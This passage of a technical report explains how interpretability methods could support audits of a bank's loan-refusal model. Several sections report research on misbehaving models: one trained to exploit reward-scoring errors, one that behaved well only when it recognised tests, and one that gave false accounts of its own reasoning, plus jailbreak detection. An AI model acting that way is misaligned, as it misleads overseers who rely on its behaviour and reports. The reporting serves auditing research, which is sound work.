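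Birardi and Paulo come closest to testing whole attribution graphs. They wrote five versions of each two-step factual question and report Jaccard indices of 0.29–0.47 for the features in the graphs. However, they calculated the figure for state capitals from 1,225 pairs, which is the number of ways to pair 50 states. They therefore seem to have compared questions about different states, and the graphs for two wordings of the same question might share more features. They also report that each feature's activation pattern was highly consistent across wordings.

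Their data also show why a high overlap can mislead. The graphs for the capitals of the states containing Dallas and Oakland share 148 of the 265 features that appear in either graph, an overlap of 56%, although the answers are different. Most of the shared features play the same role in both graphs, and those alone account for about half of the influence in each. This pair overlaps more than most, but two loan applications could likewise share many features unrelated to why the bank refused either of them.

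None of these studies covers a complex query, so we don't know how much of a graph for a whole loan file would stay the same after a paraphrase.

### A protocol for testing stability

To find the features that matter under several wordings, an analyst can follow *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which keeps a fact fixed and varies the phrasing. It tracks each feature wherever it appears in the text, because the positions of the words change. It then combines the feature's scores Φ from m wordings:

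combined score = ((Φ₁^ρ + Φ₂^ρ + … + Φₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

The value of ρ can change which feature scores higher. Suppose feature A scores 4 on each of four wordings, while feature B scores 16 on one and 0 on the others. With ρ = ½, A's combined score is 4 and B's is 1, but with ρ = 2, A's is still 4 and B's rises to 8. A stability test should use ρ = ½ because it gives higher scores to features that recur across wordings.

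*Circuit-Diff* discards features whose effect reverses between wordings. That makes sense for finding a reliable core, but an auditor should list the discarded features because they are evidence of instability.

The following protocol uses one dictionary throughout, so that differences between training seeds don't affect the results. Its thresholds are suggestions, because no standard exists.

1. Before testing, write down the main reasons in the explanation, the features that support each one, and the effect that each should have on the answer.
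2. Prepare 30 rewordings, from single synonyms to full paraphrases and new layouts. Someone independent should write them, because the bank has an interest in the result, and another person should check that the facts are unchanged. If an explanation fails on 10% of all possible rewordings, there is a 35% chance that 10 random ones will all pass, but only a 4% chance that 30 will.
3. Run the model on every version. If its recommendation changes, report that separately, because the decision itself then depends on the wording.
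4. Where the recommendation stays the same, check whether the features behind each main reason are still active and how far they are above the cutoff. Compare groups of related features, since a paraphrase may replace one feature with another that has the same meaning.
5. Trace new graphs and repeat the interventions for at least five rewordings, including those on which the features changed most.
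6. Change a fact that the explanation depends on, for example by recording the missed payments as paid. The "missed payments" reason should disappear. Run the comparison on other applicants' files as well, to see how much overlap is normal between unrelated cases.
7. To look for manipulation, obtain the exact prompt behind the decision, including the bank's standard instructions. Remove or replace words that carry no relevant facts, and check whether features for sensitive matters such as nationality become active.

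The explanation fails as a general account of how the model treats these facts if a main reason loses its effect in more than one of the rewordings tested in step 5. It also fails if the reason remains after the facts behind it are removed, or if the reworded files share no more of the relevant features with the original than other applicants' files do. If the reason loses its effect in only one rewording, the report should include that failure next to the wording that caused it.

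An explanation that fails on a reworded version may still be correct for the original decision, because the model may have processed each version differently. The applicant can still rely on the interventions on her own file to understand her decision, but a supervisor can't use them to predict how the model will treat the next applicant.

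## Extending the explanation from one word to a long chain of reasoning

An attribution graph covers only one output token, even if its explanation holds under every rewording. Suppose the bank's model writes 500 tokens of reasoning about the applicant's file and then recommends refusal. A graph for the word "refuse" shows what raised that word's score when the model wrote it. By then the model's input included its own reasoning as well as the file, and the graph doesn't explain how the model produced that reasoning.

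### What has to be joined up

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. For example, the reasoning might contain "her income varies", then "repayment would be risky", and finally "refuse". The graph for "refuse" may lead back to the word "risky", which is an input to that graph, just like the words in the applicant's file. To trace the answer back to the file, the analyst needs another graph that explains "risky", and probably one that explains "varies".

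Besides the written words, later steps can depend on information that attention heads copy from the activations at earlier positions, including information the model never put into words. For example, a nationality feature could be active while the model writes "risky" and directly influence the later choice of "refuse". An analyst who follows only the written words would miss this influence.

Chance also plays a part, because models often pick the next token at random, weighted by probability. If "risky" had a probability of 55% and "manageable" had 40%, a graph can show why both were likely, but the model picked between them at random. The rest of the reasoning may depend on that pick, so a second run could have produced a different recommendation.

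### Choosing the token to explain

Most of the 500 tokens are routine, so an analyst would trace only those that seem decisive. The choice of tokens can change the explanation. If the model writes "Unfortunately, I recommend that the bank refuse", the word "Unfortunately" already makes a refusal almost certain. A graph for "refuse" might therefore lead mainly to "Unfortunately", while the missed payments might appear only in a graph for "Unfortunately" or for an earlier word.

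The explanation also depends on which alternative the chosen word is compared with. Tracing the score for "refuse" alone partly explains why the model preferred it to "decline", which is irrelevant to the applicant. The analyst could instead trace the difference between the scores for "refuse" and "approve".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that a hidden goal could influence a whole answer without producing one "smoking gun" token. For such behaviour, the paper suggests tracing back from a direction in the model's activations that represents an action, such as refusing. One way to find this direction is to average the activations over many refusals and subtract the average over other answers. Few researchers have tried this approach, in which the analyst doesn't have to pick a word but still has to pick the examples and the position in the text.

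An analyst can test the choice of which sentence to graph by running the model many times from different points in its reasoning. If 60% of the runs started just before a sentence end in refusal, and 95% of those started just after it do, that sentence is a better choice for a graph than one that raises the share from 95% to 96%.

### How far ahead a model plans

Explaining a long answer would be easier if the model determined its content early, because the analyst could then explain the plan instead of each token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looks for such plans in five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To identify a plan, the paper requires evidence that the model represents a later word, and that this representation both causes the model to write the word and shapes the text leading up to it.

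In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Of the five models, only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, while the smallest two always wrote "a". The researchers found features for the planned word that were active before the model chose the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the strength of these features by five made "an" much more likely, while doing the same to random features didn't help.

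The models planned much less when they completed rhyming couplets. The researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the models apparently kept track of the rhyme without building the rest of the line towards it. With its last word removed, the altered second line led to the new rhyme no more often than the original did under the same steering.

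A plan that reaches only a word or a short phrase ahead can't explain 500 tokens of reasoning. Larger models may plan further ahead, since planning improved with size in these tests. But the researchers found no general planning mechanism, so finding a plan in one kind of task is weak evidence that the model plans in another.

### Limits on length and computing

The same study kept only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph. The researchers describe it as the largest study of feature circuits on open models, and say the lack of open transcoders for large models is an obstacle. They also tested the behaviour of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, but their transcoders covered only the models up to 14 billion parameters.

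A limit of 7,500 features would keep less than 1% of the roughly one million active on a 10,000-token contract. Like pruning, the limit could remove a feature that changes the outcome of a close decision.

Computing a graph took a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, computing 500 graphs for one answer would take about 8 to 17 hours, though longer prompts would need more time and memory. Reading them would take 500 to 1,000 hours, at one to two hours per graph.

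In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a graph for each line of code that Gemma-2-2B wrote. They skipped prompts longer than 550 characters (about 90 English words) and kept at most 8,192 features per graph. Each graph traces the leading candidates for one next token, so most tokens in a line have no graph.

They wanted to predict which lines were wrong. They reduced each graph to measurements, such as the number of active features and the influence of the error nodes, and trained a classifier on these. When given a randomly chosen pair of Python lines, one wrong and one correct, the classifier rated the wrong one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. The best method they compared it with scored 51%, which is close to guessing. The classifier scored 68% for Java and 72% for C++.

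The 80% score makes the classifier look much more useful than it is. To catch 95% of the wrong Python lines, it would also have to flag 78% of the correct ones. When He and colleagues trained it on Java and tested it on Python, its score fell to 55%.

The labels may also have made the task easier. GPT-4o labeled the lines, with instructions to mark as wrong every line after the first breach of the task's requirements. Later lines are therefore labeled wrong more often, and they probably also have longer prompts with more active features. The classifier could partly be detecting a line's position in the program, and none of the methods compared tests for this.

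Predicting that a line is wrong also doesn't explain the error. In one case, though, He and colleagues suppressed a feature they had linked to a faulty line in a search program, and the model then wrote the line correctly. They say the main limitation of their approach is the amount of computation it needs, and they suggest tracing only the critical points in a program. An analyst would again have to decide which points are critical.

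### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose an analyst identifies each step of the model's reasoning correctly 90% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that an account of n steps is entirely correct is then 0.9ⁿ:

| Steps | Chance that the whole account is correct | Accuracy needed at each step for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 97.9% |
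| 20 | 12% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.9% |

Errors at different steps may not be independent, because they often have a common cause, such as a wrong label that the analyst uses at several steps. Errors then cluster in some accounts and leave others correct. In the extreme case, each account is right at every step or wrong at every step, and 90% of accounts are correct regardless of their length.

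Errors could also be spread as widely as possible. If no five-step account contained more than one error, half would contain one and the other half would be entirely correct. With 20 steps, every account could contain an error. At a per-step accuracy of 90%, the share of entirely correct accounts could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 90% for five steps and from 0% to 90% for 20. A regulator would need to know how often whole accounts are correct, which requires test cases where the true steps are known.

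Some errors matter more than others. The applicant may not care if the explanation misdescribes how the model averaged her income. But an explanation that gets 19 of 20 steps right is badly misleading if the other step wrongly connects her missed payments to the refusal.

### Features for whole reasoning steps

Using units larger than a token would shorten the chain. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* splits written reasoning at punctuation or line breaks and learns features for each step instead of each token. An encoder converts the earlier text and the new step into one list of feature strengths. A decoder then must reconstruct the step from those strengths and the earlier text.

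The decoder has access to the earlier text, so the features only need to encode what is new. For example, if a step repeats an income of €2,000 from the previous step, the features can indicate which number to reuse without storing the number itself. A sparsity penalty discourages storing unnecessary information, and training adjusts the penalty to reach a chosen level of sparsity.

The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell from the features if a step was correct. They used a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a harder set (MATH-500):

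| Input to the classifier | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always choosing the more common answer) | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| Token-level SAE features, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Step-level features, built on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| Step-level features, built on Llama-3.2-1B | 80.6% | 86.2% |

The step-level features did better on the easier problems, but ordinary token-level features did slightly better on the harder ones. The step-level features had a much clearer advantage in predicting a step's length and first word.

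To test whether the features carry only new information, the researchers decoded them in the context of a different problem. Language models then rated how little the result repeated the original context, and the average scores were above 4.9 out of 5. But they were instructed to give even nonsense a high score if it didn't repeat that context. The test therefore shows that the features contain little information from the original context, but it doesn't show that they preserve the meaning of the new step.

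The main limitation for an auditor is that the encoder reads finished text. The researchers conclude that models at least partly represent whether a step is correct while generating it. Their classifier can't establish this, because its features come from a network that has already read the whole step. They also used features built on the small Qwen model to score answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, so the method doesn't need the larger model's activations. The scores raised the larger model's result on the 2024 AIME from 26 to 27 of 30 problems and made no difference on the 2025 exam.

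The bank could use such features to summarise a long chain of reasoning or pick out steps to examine. But the features describe what the model wrote, and written reasoning may not match the computation behind the answer.

### Grouping the nodes automatically

Automatic grouping keeps the model's own features but reduces the work of reading each graph. *ADAG* groups features that have similar causes and similar effects. For each pair of features, it measures how similar their inputs are and how similar their effects on the output are, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If the inputs have a similarity of 0.9 and the effects 0.1, an ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is

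2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

The low score keeps the features in separate groups. Two features that both respond to missed payments should not be grouped together if one promotes refusal and the other promotes approval.

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model wrote five such prompts, including one about Texas and one about capital cities. Fixed rules then gave each feature a role, such as detecting "Texas" or promoting "Austin", based on where it was most active. Anyone can check which rule put a feature in its group.

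The automatic groups of features worked about as well as handmade ones. In 49 tests, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about other states. They succeeded 40 times with the automatic groups and 38 times with the handmade groups for Dallas. Random features never worked, and features chosen only by their influence worked at most six times. But these were all short factual questions, and related prompts are harder to write for a reasoning chain that occurred once, about one applicant.

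Grouping features by meaning alone creates another problem in long texts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* calls its own method naive because the method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the text and the influence between features. In a long answer, such a method could group a "missed payments" feature that is active on the bank statement with one that is active on the model's later summary. The diagram would then not show whether the model had returned to the statement or relied on its own summary, which might contain a mistake.

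None of these methods joins graphs for different output tokens. An analyst would have to group features consistently across all the graphs and then check the connections between them.

### Linking sentences without features

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) link the parts of a long answer in a graph whose nodes are sentences from the prompt and the answer, not features. Their method, CAGE, can measure a sentence's influence by replacing it with end-of-text markers and checking how much less likely each later sentence becomes, but it also accepts other measures. It sets negative values to zero and rescales the influences on each generated sentence so that they add up to 1.

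An invented example shows why the intermediate sentences matter:

| Influence on | File: "Two payments were missed" | File: "Her salary is €2,000" | Generated: "Her payment record is poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her payment record is poor" | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| "I recommend refusal" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The salary has three times as much direct influence on the refusal as the missed payments. But the missed payments also act through the generated sentence, so their total influence is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, compared with 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 for the salary. For a longer answer, CAGE adds up all such paths with the same matrix formula that researchers use to rank nodes when pruning feature graphs.

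Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and measured the share of relevant sentences to which each method assigned roughly the right influence. CAGE beat the methods that count only direct influence in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, but its scores ranged only from 0.15 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. CAGE also won every comparison in the main deletion tests, which remove the sentences ranked most important and check whether the original answer becomes less likely.

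Setting negative influences to zero is a serious limitation when explaining a loan decision. If a sentence about the applicant's savings made refusal less likely, it disappears from the graph, although she might want to know that it counted in her favor. The rescaling also hides how strong the influences were, because raw values of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same shares as 1 and 3. Walker and Ewetz report that dropping either rule made the results substantially worse.

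CAGE is meant as a simplified model of how influence spreads through the text, not as an interpretation of the language model's internal computation. It can show that the sentence about missed payments was important, but not whether the language model treated it as a sign of poverty or carelessness.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for models that write out their reasoning. It divides the reasoning into units and estimates how much each unit affects the probability of later ones. It needs no access to activations, and the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its results matched the models' behaviour better than those of the alternatives.

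An analyst could use sentence-level attribution to narrow 500 tokens down to a few connections that seem to matter, then examine those with feature-based attribution graphs. This would save most of the reading, but the analyst would not graph any connection that the sentence-level method missed.

### Agents that use tools

An agent's work can extend over many messages and actions. If the bank's agent looks up the applicant in a credit register, the register's reply becomes part of the model's input. A graph can show how the reply affected the next token, but not how the register produced it, so the explanation also needs a record of each tool call and its result.

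Researchers have begun to use features to study agents. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* examines the circuits behind an agent's memory using transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. These features come from the model being studied, so the researchers can change them and observe the effect.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers much longer records by giving up that connection. It feeds complete records of agents' behaviour to a separate language model and tags the text with that model's SAE features. For each feature, it combines the activations on the agent's own output into one number, such as the maximum or the average.

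This makes it possible to search many records for patterns, but the combined numbers don't show the order of events. An agent that checked the applicant's income before recommending refusal could receive nearly the same tags as one that recommended refusal first and checked afterwards. The tags also describe how a different model processes the text, so a "checking income" tag is not evidence of what happened inside the agent.

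## Comparing features with simpler ways of getting the same information

A bank that wants to know whether its model took an applicant's nationality into account can use simpler methods than a feature dictionary. It can train a simple classifier on the model's activations, change the nationality in the file and run the model again, or read the model's written reasons. If one of these methods supports the same claim as well as features would, an authority has little reason to demand an analysis of features.

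The best method depends on the claim being tested. A method may be good at showing that the model contained information about nationality, but poor at showing what a particular feature means or whether the information affected the answer.

### Detecting harmful requests

The usual alternative to a feature is a linear probe, which scores a text by taking a weighted sum of its activations. A probe needs labelled examples but no dictionary. One way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. If the average is (1, 1) without the concept and (3, 1) with it, the weights are (2, 0). Texts with the concept then score 6 on average and the others 2, so an analyst could set the cutoff at 4.

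In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with SAE features for detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's refusals, and harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as repeating a dangerous request in capital letters.

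The linear probe did better than the features on these unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Single features couldn't fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

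The dictionary was missing some of the relevant information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A dictionary that looks adequate in ordinary tests can therefore lose information that matters in an unusual case.

Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the right concepts or "harmful intent" is too complicated to build from a few of them. The same problem could arise with "high credit risk". The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority because of these findings and negative results from other groups, but kept SAEs as a tool.

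### Probing on 113 datasets

The result on harmful intent may be specific to that task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results are also for Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two kinds of example and trained a classifier on them.

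They tested whether adding these classifiers to a researcher's existing tools would help. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best method, first from five ordinary methods and then from a set that also included the SAE classifiers. They then measured each chosen method on separate test data. Choosing the method before testing prevents a researcher from trying many dictionaries and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test.

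With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also did not improve average performance when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with up to half of the labels wrong, SAE classifiers did no better than an ordinary probe.

Part of the explanation is that features can be narrower than their labels suggest. One feature identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it was inactive on the French phrase itself. A bank that serves customers in two languages could therefore find that a "missed payments" feature is active on one applicant's file but not on another file that records the same facts in the other language.

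An apparent success also shrank when the researchers improved the competing method. On 60 datasets, they let the SAE classifier use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. This raised its win rate against ordinary last-token probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. But an ordinary probe can also learn which tokens to use, and when the researchers added such a probe, the SAE's win rate dropped to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative. An authority should therefore ask what a feature-based method was compared with and how much effort went into the alternative.

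### Detecting a concept and changing the answer

Probing tests only whether a method can detect a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether the method could steer a model to write about it, using 500 concepts, two Gemma models and 144 training examples per concept. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

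| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

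The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers chose features using labelled examples instead of published labels, so much of the problem was in the labels rather than the dictionary. Wu and colleagues note that the automated labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But even the better-chosen features barely beat a classifier that only counted words. A good detection score also does not prove that a dictionary contains the model's own concepts, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries scored almost as well as trained ones.

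The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. The direction that best detects a concept may not be one the model uses to produce its answer. For the bank, a probe that detects nationality is weak evidence of discrimination, because any model given a file with passport details may represent nationality somewhere.

Prompting steers models better than features do, but this advantage has limited relevance to explanations. Being able to make a model write about baseball with a prompt doesn't explain why it refused a loan application. Steering is useful in an explanation because it tests whether a feature's direction has the effect its label predicts, and prompting can't perform that test.

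### Better labels in 2026

The AxBench result for steering now looks too pessimistic. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features active on many tokens in posts with a given tag and on few tokens in other posts. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little apparent effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

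For several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though prompting was better overall. Some of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on these simple, popular topics than on the published feature labels. But features nearly caught up with prompting on how well the answers included the concept, so easier concepts are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

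The most useful finding for an auditor is that steering got only modestly worse when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering features by their effect on the output. Labels based on when a feature was active were therefore often right about what the feature does as well. Each label still needs to be tested, because the method selected the clearest matches from a large dictionary. The method also needs labelled data, as a probe does, so it loses one of the main advantages of SAEs.

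### Finding factors nobody suspected

In the comparisons so far, the researchers had already chosen a concept to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that features are least useful in this case, because someone who knows what to look for can train a probe or write a prompt instead. Features are more useful when an analyst doesn't know which concept to look for, because a dictionary provides a long list of candidates to search.

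In a study of news headlines, researchers selected SAE features that predicted how much engagement a headline received, labelled them and treated the labels as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. Another study searched the human ratings used to train chatbots and found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

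Unreliable features do less harm when an analyst uses them only to search for patterns, because the analyst can then test those patterns without them. Suppose a search of 10,000 loan files suggests that the bank's model tends to refuse applicants whose statements mention gambling. The analyst can mark which files mention gambling, without looking at any activations, and check whether the model refuses those applicants more often. This check includes any files that mention gambling but that the feature missed.

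The DeepMind team's experience supports this argument. While inspecting features, the researchers noticed one that responded to question marks. In their training data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks instead of harmful intent. They corrected this and other flaws before comparing the probe with the features. Inspecting features therefore contributed to the probe's near-perfect result, although the probe outperformed the features.

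Researchers can also make such discoveries with ordinary classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that often did not match the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They checked 1,000 of the sentences with three language models, and the majority answer differed from the label in 25% of cases. An ordinary classifier also led them to suspect that some labels were wrong. In a dataset of human and AI writing, they found a shortcut that an ordinary classifier could reveal too: the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

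Features were still more convenient, because many already had labels and each could point to a different pattern, whereas an ordinary classifier combines everything that separates two groups into one direction. The distinction between known and unknown concepts therefore describes fairly well where features have been useful so far, but it doesn't show that features are necessary. Peng and colleagues themselves point to increasingly positive results on known concepts. They also count the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku as a success, but they cite no comparison with a simpler method for these graphs, as there was for the headline study.

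*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested discovery more directly. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Four teams that had not been told what was wrong with the model then tried to find out. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAE features, attempts to provoke suspicious behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed.

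This is encouraging for audits with deep access, but it doesn't show how much the features contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. An authority investigating a bank's model would rarely have that data. The exercise also had a definite answer to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

### Changing the file and running the model again

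For a disputed loan refusal, the simplest test is to change a fact in the file and rerun the model. If the model recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs on the original file and in 30 of 100 when the missed payments are recorded as paid, the missed payments clearly affected the recommendation. The test needs no access to activations, and it produces the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested might be enough. A drop from 90 to 85 could easily be due to chance, so detecting smaller effects takes more runs.

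The test can miss real causes when there is more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has missed payments or high debts, and an applicant has both:

| Version of the file | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Original | Refuse |
| Missed payments removed | Refuse |
| High debts removed | Refuse |
| Both removed | Approve |

If a model's answer changes only when two facts are changed together, an analyst who changes one fact at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination works for two facts but soon becomes impractical, since 20 facts have over a million combinations. Features can help by suggesting which facts to test together.

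Changing only one thing can also be difficult. If the bank changes an applicant's nationality from Polish to Austrian, her surname and her transfers to Warsaw may still reveal her background. Removing those makes the file less realistic and changes other information. The same difficulty applies to sentence-level methods such as CAGE.

Rerunning the model therefore gives strong evidence about which facts in the file affected the answer. It can't show the internal steps between those facts and the answer, such as whether the model treated the transfers as a sign of foreign nationality or as regular spending. If a court required an account of those steps, the bank would need another method.

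### What the model says about itself

A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to read, and sometimes it is accurate. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently performed the calculation it described when asked for the square root of 0.64. When a user suggested that the answer to a much harder problem was 4, the model wrote out a plausible calculation, but the attribution graph indicated that it had worked backwards from the suggestion to choose an intermediate result that would lead to 4.

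The model's explanation of its own method could also be wrong without any hint from the user. The graph for 36 + 59 had separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, but the model's explanation described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. A reader could not tell from the text that this explanation was wrong.

Rerunning the harder problem with a different suggested answer could have exposed the user's influence. It would not have revealed the model's false description of how it added, because the method it described and the one it used give the same sums. This is a good reason to examine the model's internal activity, although the graphs also contain errors.

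Since the model's later tokens depend on its written reasoning, an analyst can test a stated reason by editing the sentence that contains it and letting the model continue. Suppose the reasoning includes "her income varies", and the model recommends refusal in 90 of 100 continuations. The analyst then changes the sentence to "her income is steady". If the model still recommends refusal in 88 of 100 continuations, the stated reason probably had little effect. If the number falls to 20, the reason mattered. This test can't reveal reasons that the model never wrote down.

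### Reading words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for putting into words some of the model's internal activity that doesn't appear in its output. The lens lists the words an activation would make the model more likely to write, now or later in the text.

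For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation h affects the model's final-layer activations at that token and every later one. They average the result over 1,000 prompts, which leaves the activation's general tendency and removes much of what is peculiar to one prompt. The averages form a table J, and the lens calculates

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its last activation into token scores, norm is the model's normalization, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each direction in the lens belongs to one token, so nobody has to invent a label. But the label has a narrower meaning than a feature's label. If "risk" is near the top of the list, the activation tends to make the model say "risk", which doesn't show that the model has detected a risky applicant.

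In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence without writing any of the calculation, while the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

They also tested whether these directions affect what the model says. When they asked it to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

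The researchers then split a more general direction for each concept into two parts. The first part, built from 16 lens directions, typically held only 6–7% of the original direction's variance. Swapping this part succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder. This is good evidence that the lens finds what the model can report. But the lens never captured more than 10% of the variance in activations, so it leaves out most of the model's internal activity.

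The lens can also provide information that behavioural tests don't. In safety evaluations, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised it was being tested. When the researchers removed the representations behind these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in tests where it had previously behaved well. Its earlier good behaviour was therefore poor evidence of what it would do in real use. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward systems, the lens showed "reward" and "bias", though the researchers already knew how that model had been trained.

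Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model a passage that had to continue in the past tense. When they asked only for the next word, the model used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. It appeared when they asked about the time of the events. So the model can use information that the lens doesn't show, and an auditor who finds no sign of nationality in the lens can't rule out that it influenced a refusal.

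A word can also appear in the lens even if the concept didn't affect the answer. When the researchers told the model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared more often than when they didn't mention it. A bank that instructs its model to disregard nationality might therefore cause "nationality" to appear, even if the model follows the instruction. To show that nationality affected the recommendation, the analyst would have to remove the nationality direction and see whether the recommendation changes.

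The basic lens is also limited to single tokens, so it has no direction for a phrase such as "debt-to-income ratio", and its output in roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, though *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. The method requires access to activations but not a feature dictionary, so it is an obvious first check before a full feature analysis.

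### Choosing a method for the question

For one disputed refusal, the bank could start by changing the facts and rerunning the model, because this requires the least access and gives the applicant something she can use. Features become worth using when the dispute is about an intermediate step, or when a supervisor suspects that many decisions share a cause nobody has thought to test.

| Question | Method to try first | How to check the result | What it can still miss |
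|---|---|---|---|
| Would different facts have changed the recommendation? | Change the file and rerun the model | Change facts in combination and repeat the runs | The steps between the file and the answer |
| Did the model's activations contain information about nationality? | Linear probe | Test it on new kinds of file and in other languages | Whether the model used the information |
| Does a feature mean what its label says? | Compare its activity with labelled texts | Steer with it and look for the predicted effect | Rare cases and unfamiliar wording |
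| Did a particular intermediate step affect this answer? | Attribution graph | Intervene in the original model | Steps hidden in error nodes or attention |
| What unexpected factors influence many decisions? | Search features across many files | Mark the factor in the files directly and rerun with it changed | Factors for which the dictionary has no feature |
| Did the model's stated reason matter? | Read the written reasoning | Edit the reason and let the model continue | Reasons the model didn't write down |
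| Did the model consider something it didn't mention? | Jacobian lens | Remove or swap the concept | Information the model uses without being ready to put it into words |

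## Putting together evidence a regulator could rely on

A bank that uses features to explain its model's refusal has to convince the regulator that the explanation is true. The regulator needs a file that records what the bank claimed, how it tried to disprove the claim, and what it found. A readable attribution graph isn't enough, because another analyst might produce an equally readable one that supports a different explanation.

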